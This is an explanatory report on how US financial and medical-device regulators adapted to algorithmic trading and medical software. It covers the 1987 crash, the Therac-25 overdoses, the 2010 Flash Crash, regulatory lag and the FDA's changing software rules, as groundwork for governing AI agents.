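# How well financial and medical-device regulators adapted to algorithmic trading and medical software, and what that predicts for AI agents

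## The two technologies, their regulators and how adaptation is judged

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders, with little or no human action on each one. Software as a medical device is software that performs a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, such as a program that reads brain scans and alerts a stroke team. In both fields, software took over judgements that trained people used to make, and a regulator already oversaw the field when this happened. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversaw share trading as the exchanges computerised from the 1970s onwards. Since 1995, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved programs that examine medical images.

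An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in other systems, with limited human approval of each step. A company might tell an agent to renew its supply contracts, and the agent would then read the old contracts, write to suppliers, compare their offers and place orders. Some failures would look like accidents, with a date and a victim. Others would come from gradual risks, whose harm builds up from many small effects, with no single accident to reveal it. If agents at thousands of companies each leaned slightly towards large suppliers, many small suppliers could be gone in ten years, though no single purchase would look wrong. The record of the financial and medical-device regulators bears on whether institutions built like them would handle gradual risks from AI agents.

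### What a trading algorithm does with an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the fund's broker uses a program to split the "parent" order into many small "child" orders. The program decides when to send each one, at what price and to which market, and it cancels and resends orders as prices move. The choice of market matters because the same share trades in many places. For September 2009, the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) counted about 32 dark pools (private venues that do not publish their best prices) and more than 200 brokers that filled orders in-house, in addition to the exchanges. A person at the fund chose the share and the quantity, but no person chose the individual orders.

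High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on very fast reactions and sends and cancels very many orders. In its most common form, a firm offers to buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.01. If other traders accept both offers, the firm earns the one-cent difference, often with a small rebate from the exchange. When the market moves, the program withdraws its offers before someone can trade against an outdated price. The SEC put cancellation rates for this strategy at 90% or more, with many orders lasting a second or less. It also reported estimates that high-frequency firms accounted for half of US share volume or more, but acknowledged that the term had no clear definition, which makes it harder to write rules for.

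Trading became automated slowly at first, then very fast. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) began to route small orders electronically in 1976, and a 1984 successor took orders of up to 2,000 shares. Those orders still went to a specialist, the floor dealer in charge of a given stock. As late as the early 1990s, specialists "still had to basically press the button", according to an SEC economist quoted in the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. Floor members owned the exchange, and they welcomed technology that didn't threaten their position. Competitors had no stake in preserving the floor, and one of them, Instinet, ran an electronic network on which institutions could trade without a broker. Founded in 1969, it handled about 13% of the NYSE's volume by 1990, according to the Society.

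The floor's decline owed a good deal to a rule. Until 2005 other markets had to respect a better price on the NYSE floor even though a human being had to act on it. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted that year, removed this protection for manual quotations, and in October 2006 the NYSE opened its quotations to fully automated trading. The SEC figures for NYSE-listed stocks show what followed:

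| NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's own share of trading volume | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| Average time for the NYSE to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some kinds of algorithmic trading may make periods of stress worse.

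### What medical software does

PAPNET, an early example, looked for cervical cancer by rescanning Pap smears that a laboratory had already passed as normal. Laboratory staff examine smears under a microscope for a few abnormal cells among tens of thousands, and in the mid-1990s they missed abnormal cells about 30% of the time. PAPNET used conventional image processing and a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to pick out the 128 most abnormal-looking cells, then enlarged them for a person to check. *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*, in the Spokesman-Review, reported a test in which the system caught 517 of 534 abnormal samples. The FDA's advisers insisted that doctors use it only to check a diagnosis, not to make one.

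The FDA approved PAPNET on 8 November 1995. Medtech Insight's *In Brief* records that AutoPap, a rival product that did a similar job, had won approval that September. Many accounts nevertheless call PAPNET the first AI medical device. It sold poorly, probably because laboratories saw little gain from expensive rechecks of negative results.

Later products came closer to making the decision. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious regions on mammograms for a radiologist. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which autonomously examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. *Non-Melanoma Skin Cancer Detection in the Age of Advanced Technology*, a review that covers the device in passing, reports that it was almost 90% accurate in a study of 900 patients.

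By June 2026 the FDA's public list held roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). None of them appeared to use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Authorisations rose from an average of 1.8 a year between 1995 and 2014 to 264 a year between 2023 and 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, a trade-press report on a study of the list. Radiology accounted for 76% of the total. By the version of 4 September 2026, the list had grown to 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

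These totals count authorised devices that use AI, a category that only partly overlaps with software as a medical device. The list includes scanners and other hardware with AI inside, and leaves out medical software that uses no AI. The FDA compiles it by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and adds older devices retrospectively, so the count for a past year can rise.

### Who regulates what

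The SEC regulates US markets in shares and options on shares. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Both agencies write binding rules, examine firms and seek civil penalties, while the Justice Department handles criminal cases. Self-regulatory organisations do much of the daily policing. These are exchanges or industry bodies that write and enforce rules for their members under a government regulator. Each stock exchange supervises its own members and must file rule changes with the SEC. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does the same for brokers, and can fine or expel them.

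This division of labour leaves gaps in oversight. In 2010, whether a high-frequency trading firm was a registered broker and FINRA member depended on how it organised its business. US government bonds trade both directly and through futures, and The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* pointed out that the exchange company CME could see most of both kinds of trading, while no regulator could.

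Medical software has one main regulator in the United States, the FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health. It can regulate only software that meets the legal definition of a device, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of health software from that definition. The centre reviews devices before sale, receives reports of injuries and malfunctions, inspects manufacturers and can order recalls.

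FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I is low risk, and most of its products, such as elastic bandages, need no review before sale. Class II is moderate risk and includes most AI-enabled devices, and Class III is high risk. According to FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation*, regulatory control increases with each class, although makers in every class must register and report adverse events.

A device that needs review can reach the market by three main routes. 510(k) clearance, the usual route for Class II, requires the maker to show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, meaning a device already legally sold. Critics object that similarity to an existing device does not prove benefit. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that carry low or moderate risk and have no predicate. Devices authorised this way can then serve as predicates. Premarket approval, the route for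 Class III, requires scientific evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, and FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* calls it the most stringent type of submission. PAPNET went through premarket approval, but few of its successors did. Of the 1,430 AI devices in the study that AuntMinnie reported, 1,376 came through 510(k).

In the European Union, national authorities supervise trading under a law called MiFID II, and the European Securities and Markets Authority coordinates them. National governments designate private certifiers, called notified bodies, to review all but the lowest-risk medical devices. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority regulates trading, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates devices.

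### Licensing firms and reviewing products

US financial rules mostly license firms and leave the testing of algorithms to them. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, issued in 2015, states that firms must have procedures to review and test any trading algorithm they use. It lists practices for them to consider, such as keeping testers separate from programmers, starting a new algorithm at limited size, and having a way to switch it off in very few steps. No official examines the algorithm before it trades. In 2016 the SEC approved a tighter FINRA rule that required people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register, but the algorithms themselves still needed no licence.

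The FDA reviews a particular medical device at a particular time, expecting it to stay largely the same, and a significant later change generally needs a new submission. This suits a hip implant better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Congress responded in 2022 by authorising predetermined change control plans. The FDA approves the plan with the device, and the maker may then make the software changes listed in it without a new submission.

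The two approaches differ in emphasis, since device makers must also run quality systems and the SEC reviews the rules of exchanges, but the difference still determines whether the company or an outsider checks the product first. A trading firm can change its algorithm overnight, and the regulator may hear of a bad change only after someone has lost money. A device maker usually has to persuade an outside reviewer before the first sale, which delays the sale, and the reviewer concentrates on the version submitted.

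### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, is a leading proponent of the idea that law falls behind technology, which is known as the pacing problem. He argues that technology develops at an accelerating rate, while legislatures, agencies and courts work no faster than before and perhaps more slowly. As a result, some problems are governed by obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he recommends soft law for AI, meaning non-binding standards, codes and guidance that set expectations, but admits that it is far from a perfect tool.

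In *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology* (2025), Alessio Azzutti, who teaches law and technology at the University of Glasgow, set EU financial rules beside developments in trading technology on a timeline. Azzutti found that the rules had consistently trailed the technology and that the gap is widest now, about a decade after the last major reform. Azzutti calls the exercise somewhat simplistic, and the order of dates proves rather little, because legislators seldom write rules for technology that does not exist yet.

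Better evidence for the pacing problem would be delays that grow from one episode to the next, serious harm that recurs while a known remedy waits, or widely used products that no rule covers. Evidence against it would be rules that arrive before the harm, or old powers that apply easily to new machines, and some of this evidence exists. In January 2010, the SEC proposed the Market Access Rule, which makes brokers apply risk limits to every order before it reaches an exchange. The Flash Crash, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, came that May. The FDA handled PAPNET with an approval route that Congress had created in 1976. Regulation NMS helped push the NYSE to automate, so the law was partly driving the technology in that case. But *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025) argues that regulators will need flexible mechanisms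 to keep up with AI.

### Five tests of adaptation

Speed is only part of adaptation, since a rule adopted quickly can still miss the firms that matter or go unenforced. Judging regulators by five tests together is fairer than judging them by speed alone.

| Test | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How long did the public wait for protection? | Regulatory lag: the time from a first serious harm to a binding rule, or to the day the rule's machinery works in full |
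| Coverage | Do the rules reach the firms and products that cause the harm? | Exemptions, and the share of activity outside the rules |
| Ability to see | Can the regulator find out what a system did, and notice if it gets worse? | Order records, failure reports, time needed to reconstruct an event |
| Ability to punish | Does a breach cost more than it earns, and do the people responsible pay? | Penalties set against profits and losses; cases that failed for want of proof |
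| Independence from industry | Will the regulator act when the firms it oversees object? | Rules that survived lobbying or gave way to it; sources of funds and staff |

None of these measures gives a clear score. Lag depends on which response counts as the end point. US exchanges had a pilot scheme of trading pauses for single stocks within weeks of the Flash Crash, but the SEC Historical Society dates the roll-out of its fuller replacement to 2013 and 2014. Independence is even harder to measure. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry acts to steer its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A regulator that agrees with an industry may have been persuaded by a good argument, so showing capture requires evidence of what the industry did and what the public lost as a result.

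The tests also depend on one another, and for gradual risks they depend mostly on the regulator's ability to see harm. Regulatory lag is measured from the first serious harm. If the harm comes in small pieces that nobody records, the lag has no start date, and a slow regulator can look like one that had nothing to do.

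## What set off new rules, and how long they took

Most of the rules that now govern automated trading and medical software came after an accident that the public could see. Regulatory lag has two possible end points. The lag to a rule ends when an authority adopts a binding rule, and the lag to full operation ends when the systems the rule requires work for everyone it covers. A regulator may adopt a rule in months and then wait years for firms to build those systems.

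### October 1987: selling by formula

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by more than 22%, its largest one-day percentage loss. GAO, Congress's auditor, put the loss over the first 19 days of that month at about 34%, or almost $1 trillion.

Part of the selling came from portfolio insurance. An investor who fears a fall can buy a put option, which gives the right to sell shares at a set price however low the market goes. Portfolio insurers offered a substitute. Their formula required the fund to sell index futures (contracts whose value follows a share index) or some of its shares as share prices fell, and to buy back as prices rose. Selling low and buying high loses money, but the losses were supposed to be less than the price of a put.

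The plan depended on others being willing to buy. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a participant in the official inquiry recalled that funds were hedging $60–90 billion of shares this way when the crash came. Their sales pushed futures prices below the value of the underlying shares. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the shares, which lowered share prices. As share prices fell, the plan required the funds to sell more.

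President Reagan ordered an inquiry on 5 November under Nicholas Brady, a former senator. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) reported on 8 January. According to the trade press, its main lesson was that shares, options and futures were really one market. WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation* also noted a recurring theme in the report, that investors had panicked partly because halts, overloaded systems or unanswered telephones kept them from reaching the market. The task force still recommended halts, provided that markets planned and coordinated them. In October 1988, a year after the crash, the exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading when prices move beyond a set limit. The task force also wanted one agency to handle issues that cut across markets, but the SEC and the CFTC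 kept their separate jurisdictions.

### Therac-25: six overdoses in twenty months

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals had eleven, five of them in the United States. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. No government ever held an official investigation, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the fullest account and is based on lawsuits and agency files.

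The Therac-25 could treat with electrons or with X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater, because a target and a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of its energy. A turntable moved the right parts into place for each kind of treatment. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that blocked the beam if something was wrong. AECL left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software written by a single programmer. The company's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification.

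Investigators later identified two software faults. One caused both accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electrons and finished within eight seconds, while the program was still setting the machine's magnets. The program checked for edits only during the first part of this process, so one routine moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. The first patient was prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose that was far too low, so the operator pressed the key to proceed and the machine fired again. The first patient died five months after the accident, and the second died within three weeks.

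The other fault injured a patient in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added one to a counter, and it checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. An operator happened to press "set" at that moment, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

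There were clear warnings before these obscure faults were found. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could have caused it, and its engineers said no. After the next, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a switch, though it could not make the switch fail. It modified the switch and told hospitals that safety had improved at least 100,000-fold. The FDA knew of the Hamilton problem and classed the resulting recall as one where serious harm was unlikely. When Yakima staff reported a strange striped burn in January 1986, a year before the accident that exposed the counter fault, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Tyler's own physicist finally found the typing fault by practising the keystrokes with the operator until he could reproduce it at will.

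The law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, the FDA did not hear of the Marietta case until after the Tyler accidents. Texas officials alerted the FDA to those, and on 2 May 1986, three weeks after the second Tyler overdose, it declared the machine defective and demanded a plan to correct it. Hospitals kept treating patients while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts, and the January 1987 overdose happened in that period. An AECL manager said the changes already planned would have prevented it. On 10 February 1987, twenty months after Marietta, the FDA asked AECL to tell customers to stop routine use. The final plan came that July and restored independent hardware protection.

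Leveson and Turner called the FDA's response impressive for an agency with so little experience of computerised devices. That seems fair if the response is timed from when the FDA learned of the Tyler accidents, but the harm to patients had begun ten months earlier. In 1989 congressional auditors testified that the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990.

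### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

By the early afternoon of 6 May 2010, worries about Greek debt had pushed US share prices down, and there were fewer offers to buy. SEC and CFTC staff reconstructed what happened next in a joint report that September, and MarketWatch published an edited summary in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

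High-frequency traders bought some of the early contracts, but they rarely hold more than a few thousand at once. At 2:41 they began to sell, and they passed contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, and the selling program sold faster because its pace was tied to volume. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then, offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price started to recover.

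Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many firms that normally stood ready to trade had systems that paused automatically after large price moves. Their staff then had to work out whether the data were wrong, and whether exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave the firm holding one side of a deal. A significant number of these firms withdrew from the market. Orders to trade at any price were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder offers that market makers post at absurd prices to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Accenture, a consulting company, went from nearly $40 to one cent and back within seconds, according to IT Brew.

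Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices. The exchanges and FINRA cancelled these trades after the close. An investor who had sold at half the 2:40 price got no relief, because that sale fell short of the 60% cutoff and was not cancelled. Many market participants complained that the process was opaque.

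The market-wide circuit breakers introduced after 1987 did not trigger during the 2010 flash crash. They covered only very large falls in the whole market, so they did not stop individual shares from trading at one cent. On 10 June, the SEC approved pauses for individual shares in the S&P 500, five weeks after the crash and sixteen weeks before the joint SEC-CFTC report on it. Regulators could act before they knew the cause because a pause after a 10% price move works the same way whatever caused the move.

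The cause of the crash is still disputed. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was no single culprit. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used CFTC records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They concluded in a 2014 revision that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at a good price before slower traders could reach them. For the published version, they compared traders' holdings with prices second by second. As prices fell, the relationship stayed the same for high-frequency traders but changed for slower market makers. These two findings are consistent, because a strategy that does little harm on a calm day can deepen a crash without changing. The researchers could not measure the cost to market makers because the CFTC had shut off academic access to the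 data after their first results.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, thought the trouble had been building for longer. Market makers lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, a danger the paper calls order toxicity. The three estimated it by dividing trading into blocks of equal volume and averaging the imbalance between buying and selling across blocks. By this measure, toxicity rose in the hours and days before the crash, which would give market makers a reason to leave. Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that the measure peaked after the crash and predicted short-run volatility poorly. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) replied, in a paper with the same title, that their critics had attacked a method the three did not advocate. The dispute matters to regulators because a reliable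 measure would have given them a warning.

Other researchers put more weight on market structure or the size of the sale. A study described in INSEAD Knowledge found that prices for the same shares drifted apart across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares where this happened first were the first to fall. Kyle and Obizhaeva linked each of five crashes to a large sell order, contrary to the common view that such orders were too small to move prices so far. In 2015 US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of manipulation.

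### October 2014: a crash in reverse

On 15 October 2014 the price of US government bonds shot up and fell back within minutes. Banks use the interest rates set in this market to price much other lending, so a failure there could do more damage than a brief fall in share prices. Five agencies took nine months to produce the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015), and found no clear, single cause.

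They did find some odd behaviour. Banks cut back their trading during a six-minute window, and for a time offered to buy few bonds or none, according to InvestmentNews' *Banks and speed traders faulted for huge Oct. 15 Treasury price swing* (2015). Some firms' programs were trading with other programs at the same firm. Such trades made up 14.9% of those in ten-year bonds and 11.5% of those in the matching futures, according to Jaswal's *Fixed income markets and 'self-trading'* (2015). A trade group for fast trading firms said in a statement published by FIA (2015) that the same report confirmed its members had kept supplying offers throughout.

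The swing in government bond prices in October 2014 led to much less new regulation than the Flash Crash. FINRA's members had to report their trades in the bonds from July 2017, 33 months later, but regulators added no equivalent of the single-stock halt for direct trading in them. One likely reason is that the official report found the market as liquid and efficient as ever by many metrics. Fortune's *Treasury traders will trade with themselves, when no one else will* (2015) pointed out that regulators wrote the report and were probably somewhat biased. Another likely reason is that the public saw little of the event, since prices recovered and no small investor had sold a bond for a cent.

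### How long the rules took

The table gives both lags for five measures. Design controls are rules on how a manufacturer must plan, test and document a device while developing it.

| Measure | Starting event | Binding rule | Lag to a rule | Full operation | Lag to full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock halt | Flash Crash, May 2010 | June 2010, as a pilot | 5 weeks | 2014, when price bands had replaced it | About 4 years |
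| Market Access Rule | Flash Crash, May 2010 | November 2010 | 6 months | November 2011 | 19 months |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Flash Crash, May 2010 | July 2012 | 26 months | May 2024, with customer records | 14 years |
| Design controls for device software | First Therac-25 overdose, June 1985 | October 1996 | 11 years 4 months | June 1998 | 13 years |
| Predetermined change control plans | No accident; FDA paper, April 2019 | December 2022, by statute | 3 years 8 months from the paper | December 2024, with final FDA guidance | 5 years 8 months from the paper |

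Trading pauses were the quickest measure and required the least change, because exchanges already had their own and a pilot could begin with the largest companies. The Consolidated Audit Trail, a US database of orders and trades across all share and option markets, required new reporting systems at exchanges and brokers. Design controls changed how device makers develop their products.

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The SEC had proposed the Market Access Rule four months before the Flash Crash, so the six months from the crash to adoption are a poor guide to how long the SEC took to recognise the problem. The FDA based its case for design controls on a wider review of device recalls as well as Therac-25. The 13 years are therefore how long patients waited for design controls after a known software disaster, but only a rough measure of how long the FDA took to respond to it.

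### Rules that came without an accident

The evidence that disasters cause rules goes beyond a few famous cases picked because rules followed them. The SEC Historical Society traces a 2014 regulation on exchanges' computer systems to a run of failures, including one during the share offering of the exchange BATS in 2012 and a three-hour shutdown of Nasdaq's price feed in 2013. But an accident may lead to little new regulation, as in October 2014, and some rules were introduced without one.

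Germany's high-frequency trading law took effect in May 2013, though German markets had suffered nothing like the American Flash Crash three years earlier. It required high-frequency firms to hold a licence from the financial supervisor BaFin, even if they traded only with their own money. Traders had to mark orders that came from algorithms, and exchanges had to charge extra for excessive numbers of orders. Comparable EU-wide rules did not apply until January 2018. The German law is good evidence that a legislature can act before its own market has an accident, but weaker evidence that it would act without an accident anywhere, since the American crash was well known.

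The FDA's 2019 paper on medical algorithms that change after approval is a clearer example of regulators acting without an accident, since no patient injury prompted it. It proposed what became predetermined change control plans. However, it was a non-binding discussion paper, and manufacturers wanted to update their products without repeated submissions. Rules that mainly impose costs, such as the German law, have fewer supporters in the industry, so an accident may matter more to their chances of being adopted.

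The Market Access Rule is one of the costly rules. The SEC proposed it because some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges without checking them first. The Flash Crash happened after the SEC proposed the rule but before it adopted it, so it is hard to know whether the SEC would have adopted the same rule without the crash.

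## Which firms and which software the rules cover

The Market Access Rule applies to brokers, so its limits reach a firm that trades its own money through an outside broker only indirectly, through that broker. Software that does not meet the legal definition of a medical device needs no FDA approval, even if many doctors rely on it, and its maker does not have to report failures to the agency. Legal definitions therefore determine what a regulator can stop and much of what it can find out.

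### Early definitions of medical software

In US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress wrote that definition in 1976 with physical objects in mind. The FDA first explained how it would treat software in 1987, in a draft policy that it updated in 1989. According to Kim's *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (2026), the draft classed some stand-alone medical programs as devices but generally did not regulate those whose output a competent person could check before it affected a patient.

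Vincent Brannigan, a professor of consumer economics at the University of Maryland, told Congress in 1986 that FDA staff thought of software as "some kind of new bedpan". Brannigan agreed that a program inside a machine was part of the device, but thought a program that only evaluated patient data was too far from a physical object to fit the definition.

The FDA never finalised the draft and formally withdrew it in 2005. Regulators had decided that a single policy for all software was impractical because the technology was growing more complex so quickly, according to Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps*. FDA Law Blog's *When it Comes to Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017) judged that the agency coped reasonably well without the draft for some years afterwards.

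Smartphones made the question urgent again, and in September 2013 the FDA issued guidance that sorted mobile apps by risk. An app that turned a phone into a heart monitor needed the same review as any other heart monitor, while an electronic medical textbook did not count as a device. The FDA announced "enforcement discretion" for apps that might meet the definition of a device but posed little danger, such as those that help patients keep track of a chronic illness. This meant it would not enforce the device requirements against them. Cortez (2014), a legal survey of mobile health, found that federal regulators were sympathetic to the new products, contrary to the common view that they were hostile.

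### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act turned some of this tolerance into law. According to the Congressional Research Service, it removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device. Four are for administering a health facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, keeping electronic patient records, and transferring, storing or displaying certain data. The fifth is clinical decision support software, which helps a health professional decide what to do for a patient and is excluded only if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the source of the examples below, explains how the agency interprets those criteria.

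| Criterion | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from test instruments, or patterns of repeated measurements | Uses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory | Reads a glucose monitor every 30 minutes to detect low blood sugar |
| 2. It works with medical information, such as test results and treatment guidelines | Uses a radiologist's written report | Uses the scan itself |
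| 3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement | Gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for a patient |
| 4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software | Lists treatments for kidney failure and identifies the guidelines behind them | Indicates whether to move a stroke patient to a major centre at once |

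Software is excluded only if it meets all four criteria. The fourth resembles the 1987 draft's idea that a competent person stands between the program and the patient. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by describing in plain language what data the software uses, how they developed the algorithm and how well it did in clinical studies. The FDA doubts that a professional can check the software's reasoning in an emergency. People tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, which is known as automation bias, and the FDA notes in its guidance that this tendency grows when they have to act fast. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth criterion. For other software, the exclusion assumes that a doctor who can check the reasoning will do so, but doctors in a busy clinic may not.

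A statutory exclusion is much harder to undo than enforcement discretion. To bring excluded decision-support software back under its rules, the government must give notice, take comments and find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The FDA can end enforcement discretion by changing its policy.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

The FDA did not publish its final interpretation of the decision-support criteria until September 2022, and it was strict. It treated software as a device if the software gave one specific answer where it could have offered a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. Critics, including a senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that some of these conditions had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical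 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, worried that developers might avoid putting advanced but low-risk AI into patient record systems, because combining many sources of data could bring the whole tool under FDA review (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, *FDA Oversight*, 2025).

On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the criteria, and it reissued the guidance later that month with a small correction. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA will now use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The revision also relaxes the second criterion. In the 2022 text, the test was whether doctors would normally discuss a piece of information with each other or with patients. Information they don't commonly discuss can now qualify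 if accepted sources support its relevance to care. Makers may also describe their algorithms in more general terms, which suits companies that want to keep their methods secret.

The examples show that small differences can now decide whether a program needs FDA review. A program needs no review if it estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The same program needs review if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or adds genetic data with no established relevance. Another example allows estimates of the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. A company that wants to predict heart attacks over the next two weeks has to guess whether its program needs review.

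Covington sees the revision as a softening that keeps the FDA's overall approach. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it odd that the FDA did not reinterpret the third criterion to allow single answers, but note that relying on discretion leaves the agency free to change its mind. They are lawyers who advise device companies, and they welcome much of the change, but they question whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a badly validated risk score can mislead a doctor. The agency made the revision without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for a change of this size.

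### Blood pressure on a wristband

The FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products the same day, and the effect on WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, shows how far the boundary moved. In 2025 WHOOP offered a feature called Blood Pressure Insights, which gave users a daily blood pressure estimate. The company told the FDA that the feature fell under the Cures Act's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software.

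The agency disagreed. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, called a blood pressure estimate "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever disclaimers came with it. Some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. FDA also said the feature was not low-risk. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needs treatment, and the delay could lead to a stroke or heart failure. WHOOP refused to disable the feature, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

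FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) now allows a non-invasive wearable to display blood pressure if the maker intends the figure solely for wellness, makes no medical claims and has validated the values. One of its examples is a wrist-worn product that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure. Angela Krueger, the FDA official who had signed the warning to WHOOP, closed the case on 17 June 2026. Her *Closeout Letter* (2026) cites the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, and states that the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against the modified version.

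The letter does not describe those changes, so outsiders cannot tell how much WHOOP reduced the danger and how much the FDA changed what it counts as dangerous. Requiring validated values partly addresses the concern about false readings. But the maker can do the validation itself, and the FDA does not intend to check whether low-risk wellness products comply with device rules, including those on reporting failures and getting approval before sale.

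The guidance also restricts what a wellness product can tell its user. The product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading falls outside a suitable range, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name a disease. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, but they think the guidance makes the rules fairer. Large companies had long sold heart-rate monitors on watches without review, while smaller and more cautious firms that asked the FDA about similar products were told they needed review.

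The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that the revised policy does not specifically address AI, which leaves it unclear whether the policy covers wellness chatbots.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose medical-record software serves 54% of US patients, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from data in their record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review. The FDA authorised its first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, made by Prenosis, only in April 2024.

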